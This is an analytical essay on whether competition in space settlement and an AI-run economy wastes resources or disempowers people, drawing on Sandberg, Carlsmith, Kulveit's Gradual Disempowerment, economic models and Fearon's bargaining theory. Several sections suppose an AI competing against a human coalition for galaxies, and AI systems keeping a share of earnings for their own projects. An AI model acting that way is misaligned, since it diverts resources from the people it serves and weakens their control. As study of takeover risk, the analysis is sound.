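| Speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of rest energy | Mass used per kilogram delivered | Travel time in years | Years saved by the last increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 10 kg | 1,111,100 | |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 100 kg | 1,010,100 | 101,000 |
| 0.999c | 21 | 1,000 kg | 1,001,000 | 9,100 |
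| 0.9999c | 70 | 10,000 kg | 1,000,100 | 900 |

Each additional nine requires ten times as much mass as the last and saves about a tenth as much time, so saving a year takes about 100 times as much mass as it did one step earlier.

These diminishing returns don't limit waste by themselves. If the first to arrive gets a whole galaxy, arriving a year early could justify using almost any amount of resources, as in an all-pay auction. But the possible gains in time soon become tiny. If a party used the entire mass of the solar system to deliver a single 500-tonne payload across a million light years, the formula implies that it would arrive about eight trillionths of a second after a beam of light. Nobody could build or launch probes precisely enough for such differences to decide a race.

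Dust and radiation would probably limit the probes' speed long before that. At high speed, thin interstellar gas hits a probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that a cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, and a long, thin cylinder at about 0.99995c. These limits apply to ordinary matter, and shielding might raise them. Once two rivals have both reached the limit, neither can gain a lead by using more energy.

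Reaching such speeds would take few resources compared with what settlers would gain. By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one solar system is enough to send 54,000 tonnes of probes, including their braking fuel, to each of the $10^{22}$ reachable stars at 0.96c. (The paper prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) So Greenblatt seems right about speed, at least if settlers can turn matter into energy almost perfectly. With fusion rockets, braking from 0.99c would take over four billion kilograms of fuel for each kilogram delivered, so settlers would have to go slower or find another way to brake.

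A small difference in speed can still have a large effect on shares if the civilizations start close together. Suppose one civilization's probes travel at 0.999c and another's at 0.99c. If the two start in distant galaxies, the faster one covers only 50.2% of the distance between them before they meet. If they start 10 light years apart, the faster one gets ahead in every direction after about 1,100 light years and can claim nearly everything beyond that.

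Rivals from the same planet are in the latter position. Sandberg concludes that when each can see what the other is doing, the richer group gets everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places a little faster. A united coalition with 99% of the resources would then get more than 99% of the universe. But if its 99 members raced separately, each could lose everything to a slightly richer rival. The speed limit would soften this result, since the richer group can't outrun a rival already at the limit.

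Surprise can also let the poorer group arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need about 360 years to go directly, but if it first gathers resources from nearby, it arrives after 214. Sandberg calls going directly a major strategic mistake by the richer group, which could have gathered those resources itself.

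A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that a race to launch first would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on the distance. Over a billion light years, a probe at 0.99c arrives 10 million years after light does, so a party that waited millions of years to launch faster probes could still overtake it. Over the 100,000 light years of our galaxy, the probe arrives only about 1,000 years after light. A party that takes time to reflect could therefore lose much of its home galaxy but very little of the space beyond it, unless its rival's probes already travel at the maximum possible speed or its rival uses the home galaxy to get ahead elsewhere.

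### More ships instead of faster ones

Dai first defended his view with a language model's argument that settlers would have to turn almost all local matter into propulsion. After another participant objected that the argument didn't have enough numbers, Dai agreed that it wasn't conclusive. He then argued that settlers could still gain a meaningful advantage by sending more colony ships, rather than faster ones, along with warships and escorts.

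Sandberg expects little waste from speed, but notes that settlers could use up any amount of resources by sending very large numbers of probes. Rivals already travelling at the speed limit might do this because each extra probe gives them another chance to win.

The lottery matches Dai's two-galaxy contest well. Suppose small accidents decide which probe arrives first, and every probe has the same odds. A party's chance of winning is then its share of all the probes. If it sends 3,000 and its rival sends 1,000, it wins 75% of the time, whether the probes arrive seconds or centuries apart. As in Dai's contest, two equal players would together use up resources worth half the prize, if they had that much. Greater speed takes far more resources, but that doesn't limit the waste here, because the players compete by sending more probes.

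How much settlers could burn in the race depends on how quickly they can use up a star. A star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a race lasting a million years could use at most a ten-thousandth of its light. Dai suggested that settlers might instead feed matter to small black holes and collect the energy the holes give off, which could consume a star much sooner. He also asked whether ships could cross the universe in one trip. If they had to stop after about ten times the average distance between neighboring galaxies, new colonies would keep finding unclaimed targets within range, and the contest would go on for many rounds. Neither he nor Greenblatt calculated how much settlers would burn under these conditions, so the size of the loss is unknown.

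Even if nobody burned anything, the total value of a fixed amount of matter might depend on how it is divided. Dai mentioned that black holes might be used in a way that makes a large mass worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose value grows with the square of mass. One owner of 100 units then has a value of 10,000, while two owners with 50 units each have 5,000 between them. The two owners have equal shares, but they could double the total value by pooling their mass.

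Sandberg says that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of $10^{30}$, because computing will take far less energy once the universe has cooled. If two rivals each used up their half immediately for fear of losing it, their shares would stay equal, but almost all the value would be lost. He therefore warns that early conflict could cause massive losses, although his report doesn't support the view that settlement itself wastes much. He adds that settlers can't enforce rules on each other over such large distances, so any rules have to be in place before they lose contact.

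### Settlers who want to burn things

The settlers discussed so far wanted resources for some purpose, so burning them was a loss. Settlers with the locust-like values Carlsmith describes want to burn resources for its own sake. In the two-galaxy contest, a locust would count the quarter of a galaxy it burns as a gain, so it would have no reason to agree to hold back. It might agree to burn one region instead of another, but it would still burn something.

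At the speeds in the table, a locust would find it hard to burn a whole galaxy for the 1% gain in speed in Carlsmith's example. Going 1% faster than 0.99c means going at 0.9999c, which uses 10,000 kilograms for each kilogram delivered instead of 100. To use up a galaxy of $10^{10}$ suns, the locust would have to deliver ships weighing as much as a million suns. Locusts are therefore more likely to gain an advantage from numbers and weapons than from speed. Carlsmith also raises the possibility of an arms race with them. If defense takes a lot of resources, everyone else would have to keep building weapons, and the locusts wouldn't want to stop because they love building them.

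A locust could appear without anyone designing it. Carlsmith suggests that competition may gradually favor agents that come to value power and growth for their own sake, much as selection does at Hanson's frontier. Shulman's point about correcting errors gives us reason to expect less of this, at least among settlers who deliberately protect their values.

A universe full of locusts might also contain something of value. Carlsmith points out that they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that any intelligent, self-reflective agent might be conscious. But he thinks it plausible that unconstrained competition would be really bad, and a locust world could contain a lot of suffering. In that case, counting only the resources locusts take from others would understate the harm.

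In the comments on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, one reader questioned whether locusts would burn much. The reader thought it about 80% likely that defense has the advantage in space, so that whoever reaches resources first can easily protect them. Taking no precautions against locusts would then lose roughly 20% of all value in expectation. This estimate assumes the loss is negligible if defense has the advantage and nearly total if it doesn't. It is also only as reliable as the 80% figure, which is a personal judgment.

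Physics gives it some support. By the formula above, invaders arriving at 0.99c use 100 kilograms of mass for every kilogram of ship they deliver, while the defender's ships are already there. A projectile needs only about 7 kilograms per kilogram because it doesn't have to brake. But if it comes from 2.5 million light years away at 0.9c, it arrives some 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives the defender plenty of warning. However, the commenter noted that the most efficient large structures may be too cumbersome to dodge attacks. Defenders would then have to use less efficient ones to stay safe.

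A strong defense also makes arriving first more valuable, because the first settlers keep what they claim. So although it protects settled galaxies from locusts, it could also lead ordinary settlers to use more resources in the race to claim them.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources that someone else has claimed, partly because the owner could destroy them instead of giving them up. An invader that wanted to use the resources would then gain nothing by attacking, but a locust might not be deterred, since it would have burned them anyway.

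The commenter left vacuum decay out of the definition of defense because nobody gains resources by causing it. Based on reports from the best-informed people, the commenter put the chance that agents could trigger it at about 40%. If they can, a group with very few resources could destroy everything, including galaxies that no invader could capture.

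## An economy run by aligned AI systems

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose nearly all their influence even if no one set out to beat anyone else and AI systems never revolted. Companies, governments and audiences would keep choosing AI over people because it was better or cheaper.

### How people could lose influence without a revolt

The argument starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments for labor about 60%. Companies have to make what people want because people have the money, and people have it mostly because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Cultures need people too, since an ideology that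 ruined everyone who believed it would tend to die out.

If AI can replace people in all these roles, nobody will depend on people any more, though they will still have votes and bank accounts. The losses can also reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits lobbying against laws that protect workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is rich on paper. They use these labels for the economy and culture, and we can divide their argument about states in the same way:

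| | Loss of share | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI systems direct most spending and investment, while people live on dividends or state payments | AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | AI systems produce most of what people read and watch | Ideologies that harm people spread without needing people to keep them alive |
| State | Governments live on taxes from AI profits and can ignore their citizens | A government can let its people go hungry without collapsing |

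Their example of a purely relative loss is the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped these cultures produce more elaborate art and build stronger ties between tribes, but they remain marginal in the countries around them.

The paper counts relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct most resources toward its own ends. Relative disempowerment could also lead to absolute disempowerment, since companies may stop making things for customers who account for a tiny share of their sales. Rising wages wouldn't be good evidence that people were safe, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

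Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent any of this. Defenders of strategy-stealing disagree, because it isn't obvious why you would lose your share if your AI does what you want and can compete as well as anyone else's.

### Two companies

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic of strategy-stealing proposed a test. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The critic predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

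A defender of strategy-stealing thought this setup made small differences too decisive, and suggested another. Company A wants its AI systems and their successors to hold power, while company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. Either company may have a random head start of up to three months. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power the same way A's does and let B's people decide later how to use what it gains. The only extra cost is keeping the people alive. The defender estimated that feeding everyone would take about 1% of world output, and expected this fraction to fall as the economy grew. B would then win almost half the time.

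To see how much upkeep matters, suppose two companies each start with 100 units of wealth, and whatever they reinvest doubles every year. Company A reinvests everything, while Company B first pays for its people and reinvests the rest. After ten years, A has 102,400 units.

| B's yearly spending on its people | B's wealth after ten years | As a fraction of A's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 101,377 | 99% |
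| 50 units | 51,250 | 50% |
| 100 units | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1% of each year's output | 97,394 | 95% |

The first row supports the defender. Each company produces 100 units in the first year, so one unit is 1% of its initial output. Giving up one unit every year leaves B about 1% behind A, and the gap never grows much larger.

The third row is closer to what another critic had in mind. This critic said that food is a low bar, and that letting people live as comfortably as today would take more like 100% of today's output. If B pays for that from the beginning, it spends everything it produces and never grows. But if it only feeds its people for the first three years and then provides today's standard of living, it still finishes with 87% of A's wealth. The length of the wait depends on the growth rate, and at 3% a year the same three doublings would take about 70 years.

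In the last row, the cost rises with the size of the economy, so B keeps falling behind and has only 61% of A's wealth after a century. The defender identified a central disagreement over whether keeping AI systems aligned would impose a one-time cost, as the defender expected, or a permanent one, as the first critic seemed to expect. The critic gave the example of an AI offering to build a successor that would help its owner win but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. Someone who accepted ten such offers would have a 35% chance of still being in control.

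A one-time delay can also greatly reduce B's chance of winning with an aligned AI if alignment isn't solved when the race begins. The defender supposed that B stops for a month to work on alignment and succeeds half the time. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and its AI is aligned in half of those cases, so its chance falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The defender accepted this figure but regarded the loss as an ordinary failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment.

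The critic who called food a low bar also argued that firms employing people would lose to fully automated ones. In the critic's example, a human worker costs $5,000 a month, and five AI workers, each as productive as the human, cost the same in total. A firm that employs one person and five AI workers spends $10,000 a month and gets the work of six. A fully automated firm gets the work of ten for the same money. Investors prefer the automated firm, which can cut its prices until the other goes bankrupt.

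The defender agreed that everyone might soon be out of work, but thought this was irrelevant because the automated firm's human owners would still control it and could cheaply support everyone else. On this account, most people would depend on the generosity of a few owners. The critic worried that the same competition would then occur between countries. A country that pays its citizens a comfortable income might lose to one that spends only on power, just as the firm with a human employee loses to the automated one.

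Strategy-stealing still works here, because the generous country can always copy the ruthless one. But it would have to stop being generous, so its people would keep their share of power but lose some of their welfare. They might recover that loss later if the race ends. If the race continues, the most ruthless competitor determines everyone's standard of living.

The defender claimed only that some people would keep most of the power, not that things would go well. The defender said that the situation "might really suck", with large numbers of people dying from bioweapons. Groups that weren't ruthless enough, or that didn't defer enough to their AI systems, could lose their power. Elsewhere in the discussion, the defender thought it pretty plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflict during the transition, even without any alignment problem. The claim also allows for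 a great deal of waste, since the defender said that waste would matter to it only if it consumed a substantial fraction of all human resources.

### An AI representative for everyone

A person who owns no company might still keep some influence through a personal AI that negotiates and invests on their behalf and gives them political advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such delegates. But Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that they would help only marginally, because companies and states will have AI representatives too.

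Kulveit divides today's influence, purely for illustration, into 60% for individuals, 20% for companies and 20% for states. Kulveit thinks giving everyone an AI would not preserve these proportions, because it would worsen existing imbalances. A large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers can, although people manage despite this.

The first is computing power. A company today relies on human brains, so someone who sues it faces other people and can sometimes outwit them. In future, a person with a cheap model might face a company running the best available model at full power.

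The second is coordination. Companies now lose information and time because their thinking is spread across many employees. AI could remove this handicap, which a single person never had. Even if the law limited companies to the same models as everyone else, they could run many copies that shared information and worked toward one goal, whereas the AIs representing individuals would be working for people who want different things.

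Kulveit's second reason is a problem for strategy-stealing in particular. In his illustrative numbers, individuals have 60% of all influence, so Jessica Taylor's theorem would guarantee them half of a fixed total. But if companies and states acted together, individuals would need a bloc with 40% of all influence, or two thirds of their total, to copy them. Coordinating billions of people on that scale might be harder than copying the strategy itself.

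The argument is weaker if companies and states do what particular people want. A company's gains then go to its shareholders, so the 20% still goes to people, though perhaps only a few. The defender from the two-company discussion expected this, because shareholders and directors would be foolish to put an AI in charge that served the company's mission instead of them. Kulveit sees chief executives and prime ministers more as servants of their institutions, who get money and status in exchange for doing what keeps the company growing or the state strong.

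David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, grants that AI agents aligned with one person or organization would at some point start working on the problem for whoever they serve. Whether this helps ordinary people depends on how well a weaker AI can bargain with a stronger one. Kulveit says there is no good theory of this yet, and that anyone who puts their hopes in AI representatives should be extremely curious about it. His best guess is that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

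### Who would own the machines

AI researcher Tom Davidson responded to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but he doesn't think this means they will stop receiving income. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do, competition may push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because anyone can make more copies. If AI wages stay above that cost, governments can tax them.

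Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to concentrate among a small number of people, but doesn't expect all of humanity to lose them. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, at least if they had truthful AI advisers. He guesses that solving alignment but having everyone lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

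Here, the strategy-stealing argument is mainly about humans' collective share of wealth. If a hundred people own everything, humans as a group have 100% of the wealth, but the other eight billion might still have nothing.

Kulveit replied that legal ownership may not be enough, because it is hard to own a share of the whole economy when new technology keeps transforming it, and property rights depend on a state to enforce them. He noted that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king long ago lost control over how the government spends them. Kulveit also thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed. Davidson had argued that if people have the money, they will decide what culture gets made. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. His example was anonymous accounts that influence Elon Musk's opinions, even though the people behind them have almost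 no money.

Davidson wasn't persuaded about property because, he said, people already depend completely on the state to protect it, and he didn't see why living on capital income would make them depend on it more. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that today a worker who loses all her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension might starve. In an economy without wages, anyone who lost their capital income would face the same risk as the pensioner.

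Another co-author described how powerful people could knowingly give up control. Someone might accept a deal to be rich for the next hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Each person who took such a deal would put pressure on rivals to do the same, because those who refused might not stay powerful long enough for their patience to matter.

Davidson described a similar mechanism when he tried to make the best case for the paper. Owners might increase their share relative to other people by using AI systems that spend some resources on worthless projects of their own, even as humanity's combined share shrinks. In an invented example, two firms divide a market worth 200 units. An obedient AI gives its owner everything it earns. A more aggressive AI wins three quarters of the market against an obedient rival but spends 30% of its earnings on itself.

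| | The rival uses an obedient AI | The rival uses an aggressive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner uses an obedient AI | 100 | 50 |
| Owner uses an aggressive AI | 105 | 70 |

Each owner does better with the aggressive system whatever the other does, so both choose it. They remain exactly level with each other, but each gets 70 instead of 100. The two fishing fleets had the same problem, but here the 60 units the owners lose go to the AI systems. Davidson would rightly call such systems misaligned, but in this example the owners choose them with full knowledge of what they do, so knowing how to build an obedient AI would not change the outcome.

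### Wages and ownership in economic models

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that if AI could do all valuable work, wages wouldn't fall to zero, but labor's share of income would.

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and that people and computers are interchangeable within each task. If $L$ is the number of people doing a task, $Q$ the computing power devoted to it, and $\alpha$ the computing power needed to replace one person, the amount of work done is

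$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

As computing power grows, computers take over all the bottleneck work, meaning the tasks necessary for growth. They may leave some other work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated because it won't be necessary for future growth. In the long run, output rises in proportion to computing power and labor, and each worker earns as much as the computing power needed to replace them would earn elsewhere.

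In a simplified version with one kind of work, suppose the entire human workforce is equivalent to one unit of computing power, and each unit earns 1. With one unit of computing power, total income is 2 and workers get half. With 999 units, total income is 1,000. Workers still earn 1, but their share has fallen to a thousandth.

Those wages could still be very low. An accountant earns whatever the computing power that can do their daily work would earn on another task, whether that is $200 a day or $2. The other 999 units of income go to whoever owns the computers. An accountant on $2 a day could still be rich if everyone owns an equal share of the computers, but has to live on the $2 if a few other people own them all.

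*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) draws a bleaker conclusion, that wages collapse to zero as AI-run capital accumulates. It combines human labor, AI labor, traditional capital and AI capital in a standard production function:

$$Y = A\left[\sum_i \delta_i X_i^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $X_i$ is the amount of each input, $\delta_i$ is its weight, and $\rho$ determines how easily one input can replace another. But the collapse doesn't follow from this formula, because when $\rho$ is 1 or less, as economists normally assume, adding AI capital never reduces what an additional worker produces. For example, with one unit each of human labor and AI capital, equal weights, $A=1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, output is 1 and the wage is 0.5. If AI capital grows ten thousandfold, output rises to 2,550 and the wage to about 25. Workers then earn about fifty times as much as before, even though labor's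 share of output falls from 50% to 1%.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages fall to zero, but only because the model assumes that AI can replace people in every task and that human labor then adds nothing to output. All income goes to the owners of AI and capital. The paper predicts that demand will collapse unless the state redistributes some of that income, for example through a basic income.

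These models differ in their predictions about wages, but none of them makes high wages necessary for high incomes. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) makes ownership explicit by separating capital that belongs to people from capital that belongs to AI systems. It calls the fraction of all income that goes to AI labor and AI-owned capital the power shift, $S$. If total income is $Y$, people receive

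$$(1-S)\,Y$$

A power shift of 99% would be close to total disempowerment by this measure. Whether it would also make people poor depends on how much $Y$ has grown.

### A small share of a much larger economy

Suppose people start with the entire economy, worth 1 unit, and end with 1% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold. They then have 10 units. They have lost 99% of their relative influence, but if their population hasn't grown and they divide the 10 units in the same way as before, each person could consume ten times as much.

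A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that nobles lost much of their relative power as a result of the industrial revolution, but individual nobles weren't necessarily worse off because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. The commenter thought people could likewise live well on their property, as retirees do today, in a world where AI systems held most of the power. The commenter added that AI systems may have welfare that matters morally. If so, total welfare could rise as the human share fell, even if people gained nothing.

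The way European kings lost power is less reassuring. Someone in the discussion of Davidson's notes pointed out that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and that later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

People can grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks, even if AI systems are much better investors. Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth that grow by 5% a year, and AI systems start with one unit that grows by 10%. After 200 years, people own less than 1% of all wealth but have about 17,000 times as much as they started with. An objector to the aristocracy argument asked whether AI systems would eventually own all the capital if they earned higher returns. Their share would approach 100%, but this alone wouldn't take anything away from people.

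People could still become poorer if the supply of what they need doesn't grow with the economy. A thousandfold increase in output doesn't produce a thousand times as much land. If people had to compete with AI firms to rent farmland, and had only 1% of the money that bidders were willing to spend on it, they might get about 1% of the land. At today's yields, that would feed 80 million people out of eight billion. People who already owned their farms could keep them or sell at a very high price. Better technology could also reduce how much land people need.

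The larger danger is that someone takes the 1%. The commenter who compared people to nobles replied that each of us is already helpless against everyone else combined, yet the law protects our property. An objector answered that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Both comparisons seem fair, but they apply to different situations. Human law protects weak individuals partly because those who enforce it want the same protection. If AI systems also relied on secure property to trade with each other, they might avoid setting a precedent by robbing people. But if they could make an exception for humans without weakening their own property rights, they would lose this reason to respect human property.

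The same applies if the AI systems are all aligned and a few people own them. The owners could respect everyone else's 1%, or they could take it for about the cost of overcoming the defenses that 1% could buy. They would gain only about 1%, which may not justify a fight, but a ruthless competitor could find even that worthwhile if its rivals had already cut all spending that didn't help them compete.

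Taylor's theorem guarantees nothing to a small minority, so people who let their share fall to 1% because they were getting richer would lose the protection of the strategy-stealing argument.

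## Agreements that would protect the total as well as the shares

Copying a rival's spending can restore a party's share, but the resources both sides spent are still lost. Copying protects the total only if the rival expects it before spending anything and holds back as a result. One way to create that expectation is a *matching commitment*, a credible and visible promise to copy any competitive spending by a rival in proportion.

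Suppose A makes this promise in Dai's two-player contest. If B burns $b$, A burns $b$ too, so B wins half of the second galaxy however much it burns and ends with $1 - b$. B therefore burns nothing, and so does A. A's promise alone is enough for both to end with 1.0 instead of 0.75.

### A promise to match

An agreement is harder to reach in the contest between 99 human groups and one AI, because the AI prefers fighting to a proportional peace. (Neither Dai nor Christiano works out this extension of the invented example.) If the human groups act as one player and make no agreement with the AI, they end with 1.80 galaxies and the AI with 0.10, out of a possible 2.00. A proportional peace would give the AI only 0.02.

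The AI and the coalition could still both gain from a deal that saves the 0.10 of a galaxy that fighting uses up. The AI will accept anything above 0.10, and the coalition will accept anything above 1.80, so the coalition ends up with between 1.80 and 1.90. The deal protects the total, but the coalition's share falls from 99% to between 90% and 95%.

With a matching commitment, the coalition can keep the other few percent. It promises to burn 99 units for every unit the AI burns, and to divide the second galaxy 99 to 1 if nobody burns anything. An AI that burns $b$ then ends with

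$$0.01 - b + \frac{b}{b + 99b} = 0.02 - b$$

The coalition's opponent wins 1% of the prize however much it burns, so it burns nothing, and the coalition ends with 1.98. Here the coalition uses strategy-stealing as a threat, which protects the total only because the coalition never has to carry it out.

The threat is weak because, if the AI burns something anyway, the coalition would usually do better to maximize its own wealth than to carry the threat out.

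| Burned by the AI | Burned by the coalition if it matches | Coalition's wealth if it matches | Coalition's wealth if it makes its best reply | Cost of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 1.73 | 1.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The coalition loses nothing by matching a tiny provocation, because matching is its best reply. But it would have to use up everything it owns to match an all-out effort. An AI that knows this might go all out and expect the coalition to back down.

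Suppose the AI thinks the coalition will keep its promise with probability $q$, however much the AI burns, and will otherwise make its best reply. Against the best reply, an AI that burns $b$ wins a fraction $\sqrt{b}$ of the prize. On average it ends with

$$0.01 - b + 0.01q + (1-q)\sqrt{b}$$

For holding back to be at least as good for the AI as every possible $b$, $q$ has to be at least 96%. That is a lot to ask of a promise that could cost the coalition everything it owns. But the coalition can make do with less if it offers the AI a better peace:

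| AI's wealth in peace | Coalition's wealth in peace | How likely the AI must think matching is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 96% |
| 0.03 | 1.97 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 0% |

A coalition that isn't sure how credible an AI will find its promises should probably offer an extra hundredth of a galaxy, because that leaves a large margin for the AI's doubt.

The 99 groups might also avoid the problem by agreeing to hold back only as long as the AI does. If the AI burns anything, the agreement lapses and the groups compete separately again. Each group then burns about 0.0099 for its own benefit, mostly to keep up with the other groups, and the AI ends with 0.01 instead of 0.02. No group has to punish the AI against its own interest. However, the groups would be tempted to renew their agreement as soon as it lapsed, because together they would have 1.80 instead of 1.00. An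 AI that expected them to do this would burn its 0.01 after all.

The coalition also has to see how much the AI burns. Suppose the AI can secretly burn a tenth of its resources, or 0.001 of a galaxy. If the coalition burned nothing, that amount would win the AI the entire second galaxy. The coalition would therefore burn about 0.03 as a precaution and end with 1.93 galaxies instead of 1.98, while the AI would have 0.04.

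Finally, a matching commitment works only if the AI values what it would burn. It would encourage a locust, which likes burning things, because the coalition would burn 99 more units for every unit the locust burned.

### Why costly fights still happen

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. If both could foresee the result, they could agree to something close to it and avoid the destruction. In the 99-to-1 contest, the two sides could share the 0.10 that they would otherwise destroy. Fearon argued that rational states might still go to war for three reasons: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

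**Private information** can prevent an agreement, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the coalition isn't sure whether the AI owns 0.01 of a galaxy or has secretly built up 0.04. A strong AI could get 0.20 by fighting, so it would refuse an offer of 0.10. The coalition could offer 0.20 to be safe, but a weak AI would take that too. The low offer saves the coalition 0.10 if the AI is weak, but if the AI is strong, it leads to a fight that leaves the coalition 0.20 worse off than the high offer. So the low offer is better for the coalition on average if it thinks the chance of a strong AI is below a third. At 20%, for example, it knowingly risks a contest that would destroy 0.20 of a galaxy. The AI can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, since a weak one would say the same.

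An inspection would solve this if the AI could show what it owned without revealing how to defeat it. Fearon argues that states often can't, because the information that proves their strength also makes them easier to beat.

**Commitment.** Both sides may know everything and still be unable to trust a deal, for example when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two equal rivals dispute something worth 100, and each loses 5 by fighting, whoever wins. If the first to attack wins 60% of the time, each expects $60 - 5 = 55$ from a surprise attack. No division of 100 gives both of them 55, so no peaceful deal is stable. If attacking first gave only a 52% chance of winning, each would expect 47, and an even split would hold. Even an advantage that is far from decisive can therefore break an agreement, if it raises the attacker's expected winnings above an even split by more than the attacker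 loses by fighting.

Another case is a shift in power. Suppose the coalition keeps the peace by letting the AI end the first contest with 0.15. In the next contest, the AI could burn all of that and end with 0.39, so it will demand at least that much. It might sincerely promise not to, but the coalition cannot hold it to the promise once it is richer. In Fearon's account, a state that expects such a decline may prefer to fight now, while it is still strong.

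**Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to split. Fearon gave this explanation the least weight, since rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as some pairs in the contest experiments did. Galaxies are easy to divide, and although being the first to build a superintelligence is much harder to share, the profits and the say over its use could be split. Such a split requires the winner to keep its word, which is a commitment problem again.

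Better AI might make private information less of an obstacle to agreement, for instance by making inspections cheaper. But it may not help with surprise attacks or rapid shifts in power, and it could make both more common.

### When the contest repeats

Repetition can replace a binding promise. Brookins and Jindapon's threshold for two players, a 67% chance of another round, also applies if Dai's contest repeats with a new galaxy each time. Peace gives each player half a galaxy per round, a single surprise gives almost a whole galaxy, and the permanent fighting that follows gives 0.25 per round after costs. If a player gives each round $\delta$ times as much weight as the one before, peace is worth keeping when

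$$\frac{0.5}{1-\delta} \ge 1 + \frac{0.25\,\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

The time between rounds matters a great deal. If the rivalry has a 2% chance of ending each year and the players are otherwise patient, the threshold allows about 20 years between rounds.

This doesn't work for the 99-to-1 contest. In the first round, the AI gains 0.09 by fighting and 0.01 from a proportional peace, so a return to fighting wouldn't punish it, and it would refuse 1% however patient it was.

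But repetition makes a matching commitment more believable. Suppose the AI burns everything in the first contest, and the coalition keeps its promise and burns everything too. They divide the second galaxy 99 to 1 and are back where they started, with 0.99 and 0.01. If this convinces the AI and later contests are peaceful, the coalition has 2.97 galaxies after the third contest, while a coalition that had given in and gone on fighting would have 2.52. After ten contests, the totals would be 9.90 and 4.27. A coalition that expects at least two more contests therefore has a selfish reason to keep its promise, as long as keeping it once convinces the AI.

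If there is only one contest, the coalition loses 0.81 by keeping its promise and gets nothing in return, so races that happen once are the hardest to prevent. Contests over galaxies could repeat many times, but this may not help much, because news of a broken promise would take a million years to reach settlers a million light years away.

### Easy negotiation and outright prevention

Greenblatt expected negotiation to prevent a wasteful race for space, while Dai thought that the more cautious party would still be at a disadvantage. In the 99-to-1 contest, Greenblatt's optimism about the total is justified if negotiation is easy, because the two sides reach a deal and nobody burns anything. But Dai is right about the shares. The AI still gets five to ten times its proportional share, because a deal reflects what each side could get without one. A human majority that cares about its absolute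 outcome can tolerate this, since it loses at most 0.18 of a galaxy compared with a proportional peace and can lose far more if negotiation fails. The loss would be larger against an AI with a better threat, such as a plague that only humans would catch.

Besides copying a minority or bargaining with it, a majority could stop it from doing harm, as Christiano pointed out. Compared with an open contest, the coalition would gain from preventing the AI from competing even if it lost up to 0.20 of a galaxy doing so, twenty times what the AI owns. Prevention also works on a locust, which neither a deal nor a matching commitment would stop. If matching would deter the AI, though, the coalition would gain at most 0.02 by taking everything from it.

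Carlsmith thinks that the best futures would require a lot of this kind of prevention, at least against locust-like values, and he finds that scary. His examples include a ban on creating agents with such values and enforced limits on reproduction, space colonization, technological progress and military power. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He says that people who argue for more control tend to picture their favorite version, but they might get a totalitarian one, or one as incompetent and stagnant as guilds and monopolies. He isn't sure such control is possible, because the controllers would have to foresee changes in their environment and conflicts among themselves, while still leaving room for people to learn and grow.

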